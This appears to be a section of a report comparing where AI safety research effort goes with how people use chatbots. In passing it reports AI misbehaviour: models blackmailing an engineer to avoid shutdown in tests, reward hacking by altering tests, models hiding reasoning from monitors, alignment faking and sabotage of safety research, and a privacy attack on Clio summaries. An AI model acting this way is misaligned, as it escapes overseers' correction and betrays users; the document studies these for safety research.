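The kinds of safety research have also changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports these shares of safety papers:

| Group of subjects | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding models | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

The 2020 column is probably based on very few papers. The percentages fit a total of 34, with 19 on interpretability and six in each of the other groups. So although interpretability's share fell, the number of papers on it almost certainly rose. The label "agent foundations" is also misleading for readers interested in tools like Claude Code. It means mathematical theory about ideal decision-makers, so its decline isn't evidence about research on agents that edit files and send emails.

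*Whose Safety?* counts ethics separately from safety. About 40% of ethics papers concern fairness and 22% privacy, but at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, almost half are about privacy. Work on governance and accountability mostly appears at FAccT and AIES, which specialise in the social effects of AI. A count that covers only the big technical conferences, like the one in *Brainrot*, will miss much of the research on how AI products affect people.

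*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Over the same period, the estimate for non-technical work, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500.

Six hundred full-time researchers are unlikely to have written over 2,000 conference papers in a year, since most papers have several authors. The two counts must be based on different definitions. Many people who publish on privacy or robustness probably work outside the organisations that the staff estimate covers, or work on safety only part-time. It is risky to quote either number as the size of "AI safety" without saying what it includes.

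None of these figures counts work on sycophancy or emotional reliance separately, and only one approximates the amount of work on agents. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 papers on testing how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, compared with 34 on testing other capabilities and six on weapons of mass destruction. These counts depend on how its editors grouped the papers, and they cover only one year, so they can't show a trend.

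Research on all three subjects appears to have grown since March 2025. Anthropic's study of disempowerment, the studies of harmed users' logs by Moore and colleagues, and Microsoft's detector for risky chatbot behaviour all date from 2026. Repeating the keyword search by Strauss and colleagues on papers from 2025 and 2026, with words such as "companion" and "agent" added, would measure how fast each subject has grown. The results would need to be compared with the growth of safety research as a whole, because a subject can gain many papers and still become a smaller share of the research.

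### Usage beside research

The next table puts figures from the logs beside the closest research counts. For the keyword topics, the research share is a share of the 5,105 generative AI papers from companies and universities combined.

| Subject | Share of use | Share of research | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10.2% of ChatGPT conversations in the Rutgers panel | 1.2% of generative AI papers | Partly. The search looked for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, but users mostly ask about themselves |
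| Money | About 0.6% of Claude conversations seek personal finance guidance | 0.9% of generative AI papers | Poorly. Most of the papers aren't about safety or personal advice |
| Sycophancy | About 0.5% of Claude conversations contain sycophantic personal guidance | 0.4% of generative AI papers | Partly. The papers also cover persuasion and reward hacking |
| Companionship and emotional reliance | Under 0.5% of Claude conversations; 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show heightened attachment | None of 22 behavioural papers | Fairly well by subject, but the search could miss papers |
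| Jailbreaks | About 0.35% of user turns in English LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations | 13% of company safety papers, 2022–2024 | Partly. Robustness also covers accidental failures |
| Sexual content | About 10% of English WildChat conversations | No category | No |
| Agents | No share of all AI use | The smallest category of company safety papers | No. Tool calls and chats have no common unit |
| Interpretability | Not a use | 24% of company safety papers, 2022–2024 | No |

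Even when both percentages in a table row cover the same subject, one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of papers. A conversation may take a minute and a paper a year, so dividing one share by the other doesn't measure how neglected the subject is.

The choice of figures can even reverse the result. Health appears under-studied when its 10.2% share of conversations is compared with its 1.2% share of papers. It appears to get slightly more attention from researchers than from users when the comparison is limited to health guidance, which about 1.6% of Claude conversations asked for, and to safety research, which includes about 16 of the 62 medical papers, or 2.3% of all safety papers. Both comparisons use defensible numbers, so neither is good evidence that health is over- or under-studied.

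The result for emotional reliance is less sensitive to such choices, because a count of zero gives a share of zero whatever the denominator. The search found almost nothing on relationships with chatbots published by these eleven institutions before April 2025, although people were already using chatbots for company. That gap would be smaller if the keywords missed relevant papers.

Agent research and agent use were both changing too fast for an old count to be useful. Companies had published few papers on agent safety by March 2025, but most of the evidence on how people use coding agents comes from later. A fair comparison would use papers and usage data from the same months.

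### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

All these counts measure research by counting papers, but some of the most relevant work never becomes a paper. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. A safety technique may also make a model more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of a defence against jailbreaks could help attackers. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing up a result their colleagues already know.

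Companies are especially likely to keep robustness research private for the second reason, while interpretability research is relatively safe to publish. The 13% and 24% in the earlier table may therefore understate how much companies work on jailbreaks relative to interpretability.

Secrecy can also distort trends. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published noticeably fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they suggest that it may have held some back for competitive reasons. Withholding papers would lower a count of published research even if the company's research had not changed.

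The same researchers excluded companies' system cards, which avoids counting product documents as research but leaves out a lot of testing. For example, some of OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations first appeared in a system card.

However, unpublished work doesn't always reach users. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted, in a passage quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, that it had no specific pre-release tests for sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance, but this work had not "become part of the deployment process". A complete count of OpenAI's public and private research would have shown some work on the problem, even though the company released the model without testing for it.

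Papers also differ greatly in size. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations counts as one paper, and so does an essay. Fractional credit avoids counting a joint paper twice, but it can give an organisation less credit for more work. If ten Anthropic researchers and ten from other organisations spend a year on one paper, Anthropic gets credit for half a paper, while Stanford gets credit for a whole paper that one student wrote alone in a month.

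Weighting papers by citations partly corrects for this, since influential papers tend to be cited more. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations, compared with 17 to 30 for papers from the six universities. But citations measure attention from other researchers, which also depends on a paper's age and its authors' fame, so a good study of emotional reliance published last month would get almost no weight.

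The hardest problem is that one method can serve many purposes. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues reduced emotional validation in two Llama models by adjusting a signal inside them. Their paper is about sycophancy, but it uses techniques that interpretability researchers developed for other purposes. OpenAI's deployment simulation covers many kinds of failure, including emotional reliance. A classifier that allows one label per paper would presumably file it under testing and evaluation and not count it as work on emotional reliance.

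Not every general method helps with every problem, so researchers need evidence that a method reduces a particular problem before they count papers on that method as work on the problem. Training on human feedback, for example, accounts for the largest group of papers in the earlier count, but training on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Allowing several labels per paper would be a simple improvement. Companies could also publish roughly how many people work on each problem, which would cover secret projects without revealing their results. Companies would still have to judge how to divide a general project among the problems it addresses.

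### Why benchmarks drift away from real use

Research on the right subject can still test the wrong requests. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the answers, are especially prone to this. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build benchmarks to find out why. They recruited the five through professional contacts and social media, so the interviews can suggest causes but not how common each one is.

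The developers mostly did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put his online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any company had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark after publication. Another said that updating his would require new data from real users, which was hard to get.

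The requests also change over time. One developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older benchmark of harmful health content wouldn't include. Another described online communities that keep inventing ways around safeguards. Publishing prompts is also a problem, because AI companies may train new models on them. One developer thought a prompt was valid only until he shared it, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date.

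Some of the mismatch arises when developers build a benchmark, because they need answers that people can score consistently, and people often disagree about what is harmful. The developer who worked on mental health trained his expert raters repeatedly and still found agreement hard to reach. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels. Developers often drop borderline cases to avoid these disagreements.

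Keeping only the clear cases in a benchmark makes scores more consistent but probably makes the prompts less realistic. Raters would disagree about a user who asks whether she was unfair to her sister, for example, so the benchmark will contain few prompts like hers. Yet these users are the most likely to get a flattering answer that is hard to call wrong.

The industry developers said they evaluated their own products with internal tests rather than published benchmarks. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and attempts to make the model fail, and the developers changed them constantly. If other companies do the same, outsiders can't see or check the research that follows real use most closely. Li and colleagues want companies to describe these methods publicly, and want bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to tell benchmark developers how people use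 their work. Academics without private logs can build tests from WildChat, but those will also become outdated.

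## Should research effort follow usage?

Strauss and colleagues think researchers should pay much more attention to AI products already in use. They argue that a model's behaviour in a laboratory is a poor guide to what happens in a product, because companies add search tools, filters and their own instructions to the model, and because some effects appear only after people have used it for a long time. They don't ask for research in strict proportion to usage, which would assign many researchers to tasks like recipes and cover letters.

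Common failures also affect many people now. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a fault in 1% of them occurs a million times daily, and a developer who changes the model can soon see whether the rate has fallen. Nobody can check in this way whether a research project has prevented a disaster. Anthropic also gives safety as a reason for studying its logs, because people use language models in so many ways that even extensive testing before release leaves a lot unknown.

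Some people expect developers to learn from today's failures how to make stronger models safe. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* compares this to engineers building a better bridge after one falls. The commenter also expects each well-behaved model to help oversee a slightly stronger successor.

Strauss and colleagues suggest using lawsuits to decide which harms should come first. Character.AI faces suits over companion bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and AI developers face nearly 30 suits over alleged copyright infringement. A lawsuit usually means someone took the harm seriously enough to pay a lawyer. But few people sue over small harms, and nobody sues over harms they haven't noticed, so lawsuits miss many of the harms that logs can reveal.

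Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news reports have a similar bias towards dramatic events. They searched a database of reported incidents for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase must come from three reports that each covered many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. A company that publishes an honest estimate can therefore make a harm appear to have become much more common.

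### Harms that no log contains

The Alignment Forum commenter was answering Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger argues that success with present models is weak evidence about the hardest problems. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned and expects developers to handle faults they can easily detect. For now, people can read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong, but they will lose that ability if models' actions become too complex for them to understand.

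Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks such as running a business, because this training rewards them for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. A model that developed its own long-term goals might then behave well during training just to stop developers from changing those goals. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem. In late 2025 it was still his biggest concern, and he thought developers had done too little of this training for the problem to appear. The forum post *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* draws a similar distinction between making Claude friendly and making it safe to build an AI far more capable than people.

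Hubinger and the commenter disagree mainly about whether developers will get the chance to learn from their mistakes. Hubinger replies that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and make its successor loyal to it instead of to people. The commenter expects developers to catch such a model by using other models and tools that inspect its internal activity. If Hubinger is right, the best argument for studying common failures, which is that developers can measure and correct them, doesn't apply to the worst failures.

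The most capable models may also have no public users. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that both companies have far more powerful models than those they have released. According to more than two dozen sources, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills also attributes a hack of Hugging Face to unreleased models, an incident that could not have appeared in any log of public conversations.

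These reports also make part of Hubinger's 2025 post look dated. He wrote that misbehaving models were easy to catch because they put their intentions in their written reasoning. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for whoever was monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 to write down incriminating thoughts.

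Public use will change too. Williams and colleagues warn that new products, world events and connections to other services can make past conversations a poor guide to future ones. By the time a researcher finishes a three-year project on today's most common failure, people may mostly use AI for something else.

### A frequent harm and a rare one

Frequency alone can't rank harms, because a rare one can be bad enough to outweigh a common one. A simple way to combine the two is

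expected harm = frequency × severity

Suppose harm A is bad advice that spoils someone's evening, and it occurs in 1 in 50 conversations. Harm B occurs in only 1 in 100,000, but one case is as bad as 10,000 spoiled evenings. In a million conversations, A spoils 20,000 evenings. B occurs ten times, which is as bad as 100,000 spoiled evenings, or five times the harm of A.

A funder with money for one more researcher needs to know how much harm that person would prevent. This depends on how tractable the problem is and how many people already work on it:

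**harm prevented ≈ expected harm × tractability ÷ existing researchers**

Tractability here means the percentage of the harm that a 1% increase in effort would remove. Suppose it is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, and that 10 people work on A and 50 on B. Adding a researcher to A increases effort by 10% and removes 2% of the harm, or 400 units. Adding one to B increases effort by 2% and removes 0.2% of the harm, or 200 units. The next researcher should therefore work on A, even though B does five times as much harm.

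That answer depends heavily on the guess about B's severity:

| Severity of one case of B | Expected harm from B | Prevented by next researcher on B | Prevented by next researcher on A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 400 | A, by a factor of 20 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 400 | A, by a factor of 2 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 400 | 400 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 400 | B, by a factor of 5 |

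People can easily disagree by a factor of ten about the severity of a disaster that has never happened. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' estimates of the total harm, or of people's exposure to it, span more than a hundredfold range. The severities in the table span exactly a hundredfold range, so they would just pass a similar test, even though they support opposite decisions.

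Averaging the guesses still leaves the result mostly dependent on one very uncertain number. If severities of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are equally likely, the average is 37,000, and the next researcher on B would prevent 740 units of harm, almost twice as much as on A. But the highest guess accounts for 90% of that average.

Strauss and colleagues criticise research priorities based on unlikely catastrophes, and compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs even the smallest odds. That is a fair warning about multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous severity, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who puts the probability at 20–25%. Someone who disagrees with him would need to argue that the chance is much lower or that research now wouldn't reduce it.

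The number of people already working on each problem matters just as much. With the original severity, if 50 people worked on A and ten on B, the next researcher would prevent 80 units of harm by working on A and 1,000 by working on B. Paper counts are too crude to show which case is closer to the truth.

The formula also leaves out timing. Researchers who put off work on A can still fix it later, though people will be harmed in the meantime. If B is a disaster that can't be undone, researchers have to finish the work before it happens, which is a reason to start before there are any cases to count.

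### Using logs and stress tests together

One compromise is to use logs to decide which everyday harms to prioritize, and to use separate stress tests to look for rare disasters. Williams and colleagues recommend much the same approach, using stress tests alongside their replays.

Logs are well suited to ranking everyday harms because those harms differ relatively little in severity. If bad relationship advice is ten times as common as bad advice about houseplants, a researcher can decide which to study first without a precise estimate of severity.

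Mengesha and colleagues suggest also tracking whether each use is becoming more dangerous. If cases of a harm double while use triples, the harm per use has fallen by a third. They would call this trend "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring. The label would help in judging whether a safeguard works. But twice as many people would still be hurt, so the label alone isn't a good reason to move researchers elsewhere.

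Stress tests can find failures that ordinary conversations are unlikely to contain. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for serious failures in simulated work and found new ones after Anthropic had made substantial progress on its original blackmail test. The failure rates in these simulations don't show how often such failures happen in real use. Researchers also build "model organisms", models or artificial settings in which they can study misalignment before it appears elsewhere. The name refers to fruit flies and other species that biologists find easy to study (Transformer, *No, alignment isn’t solved*). Hubinger wants researchers to use model organisms to study training on long tasks next.

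It is hard to decide how much money each side of this compromise should get. A stress test can show that a failure is possible, but calculating expected harm also requires knowing how often the failure happens. The split will therefore depend largely on people's judgement of how likely the disasters are.

Sampling risky conversations more heavily, as Williams and colleagues suggest, can reduce this problem for some harms. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of harm B, researchers would need about 300,000 random conversations. If a classifier could pick out 1% of conversations that contained all the cases, about 3,000 of those would be enough. If that 1% contained only half the cases, researchers would need about 6,000, and their estimate of B's frequency would be half the true figure unless they also sampled the other 99%.

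Researchers could also study use inside AI companies. Hubinger recommends testing models on real records of lab staff using them for AI research, where sabotage could do the most damage. A model with no public users can still have thousands of internal conversations, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. For the risks that worry Hubinger most, these internal records are probably much more useful than another million public chats, although they can't contain situations that no model has yet faced.

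### Do fixes for common failures prevent rare ones?

The choice between common and rare failures would matter less if work on one also reduced the other. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether it does, and the evidence is mixed. The paper studies agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent chooses to do something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down.

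Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools, the most common kind of use. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it didn't reliably stop Claude 4 from misbehaving as an agent, a newer and riskier kind of use.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations that closely resembled the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. However, training on situations like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

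Ordinary-looking chats worked better than test-like examples. In these chats, the user faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave advice without access to tools. Three million tokens of them produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to existing safety exercises. The exercises didn't require the tools, but agentic misalignment still fell substantially.

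This is good evidence that training on conversations can make agents safer. It is weaker evidence that research effort should follow usage, because the researchers wrote the dilemmas with a model's help instead of taking them from the most common failures in a log. The quality of the replies also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. A company that just trained Claude to flatter people less about their relationships might get none of this benefit.

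Learning one kind of bad behaviour can also lead a model to others. Reward hacking often looks minor, as when a model changes a test so that its faulty code passes. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on low-stakes examples of it learned new ways to cheat and, in some cases, misbehaved more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirms that learning to reward hack can make a model more misaligned in other ways. This is the best reason to think that a common, mildly annoying fault might deserve attention from people who mainly worry about disasters.

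*Shallow Beliefs* also tests remedies. Training in settings that were harder to cheat reduced misalignment. So did inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to break rules in general. Training the model on invented documents meant to change its beliefs about the cheating didn't work, even though tests suggested it had adopted those beliefs.

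Kutasov and colleagues had more success with invented documents. Using documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The two studies had different aims and used different documents, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a model that gives the right answers about its values will act on those values in a new situation.

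None of these experiments tests the main claim directly. To test it, researchers could find a common failure in a log, train one of two copies of a model to avoid it, and then compare the copies on serious failures the trainers had never seen. The close match between models' rankings on WildChat and Petri can't replace such an experiment.

### Researchers' access and users' privacy

Even research on common failures depends on logs that mostly belong to companies. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records. Companies would get some protection from lawsuits in return for sharing, since their logs may contain evidence against them.

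Current reporting laws mostly concern severe harms, so they would be of little use to someone studying everyday bad advice. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to a few leading developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The European Union's rules are broader, but they cover only certain systems and serious incidents, and they don't require regulators to publish the reports.

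Users have reason to be wary of wider access. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. The survey also found that people's views depended most on the conditions under which a company shares the data. A user might accept a university studying totals but object to the same university reading her messages about a divorce.

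Sharing only summaries reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attacker who planted conversations in a copy of Clio could make private medical details appear in its summaries. They used artificial patients and didn't attack Anthropic's live system. Outside privacy specialists couldn't identify anyone in the results of Anthropic's pilot, but Annamalai's team argued that this audit hadn't ruled out their attack. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because it announces a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai's team replies that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance.

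The attack would be hard to carry out now, but each new group of outside researchers adds people who know what a study will look for. Anthropic plans to require more users in each published category. This should help, but Annamalai and colleagues don't think such measures are enough without a formal guarantee.

The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy, which Strauss and colleagues want for shared event logs. It limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any published result. If *D* and *D*′ are two sets of logs that differ only by one person's conversations, and *M* is the method that produces the result, then for every possible set of results *S*

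Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more random noise. If each person contributes one conversation and ε is 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count. In a million conversations, that would hardly affect a count of 20,000 for harm A, but a count of ten for harm B could easily appear as zero or 25.

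Companies can share counts of common failures widely while strongly protecting privacy, but research on rare failures is much harder to reconcile with that protection because somebody usually has to read the conversations. A few outside auditors could do this under the same restrictions as the company staff who already read flagged conversations, and publish only their conclusions. That would expose far fewer people than a general release of logs.

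Researchers can also pay people to share their histories, as *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* did. Participants chose whether to contribute, the researchers received the conversations without direct identifiers, and only authorised team members could see them. This is the fairest arrangement for users, and it works well for common problems. But even a panel the size of the Rutgers one, with 3.4 million conversations, would contain only about 34 cases of harm B if its members were typical users.
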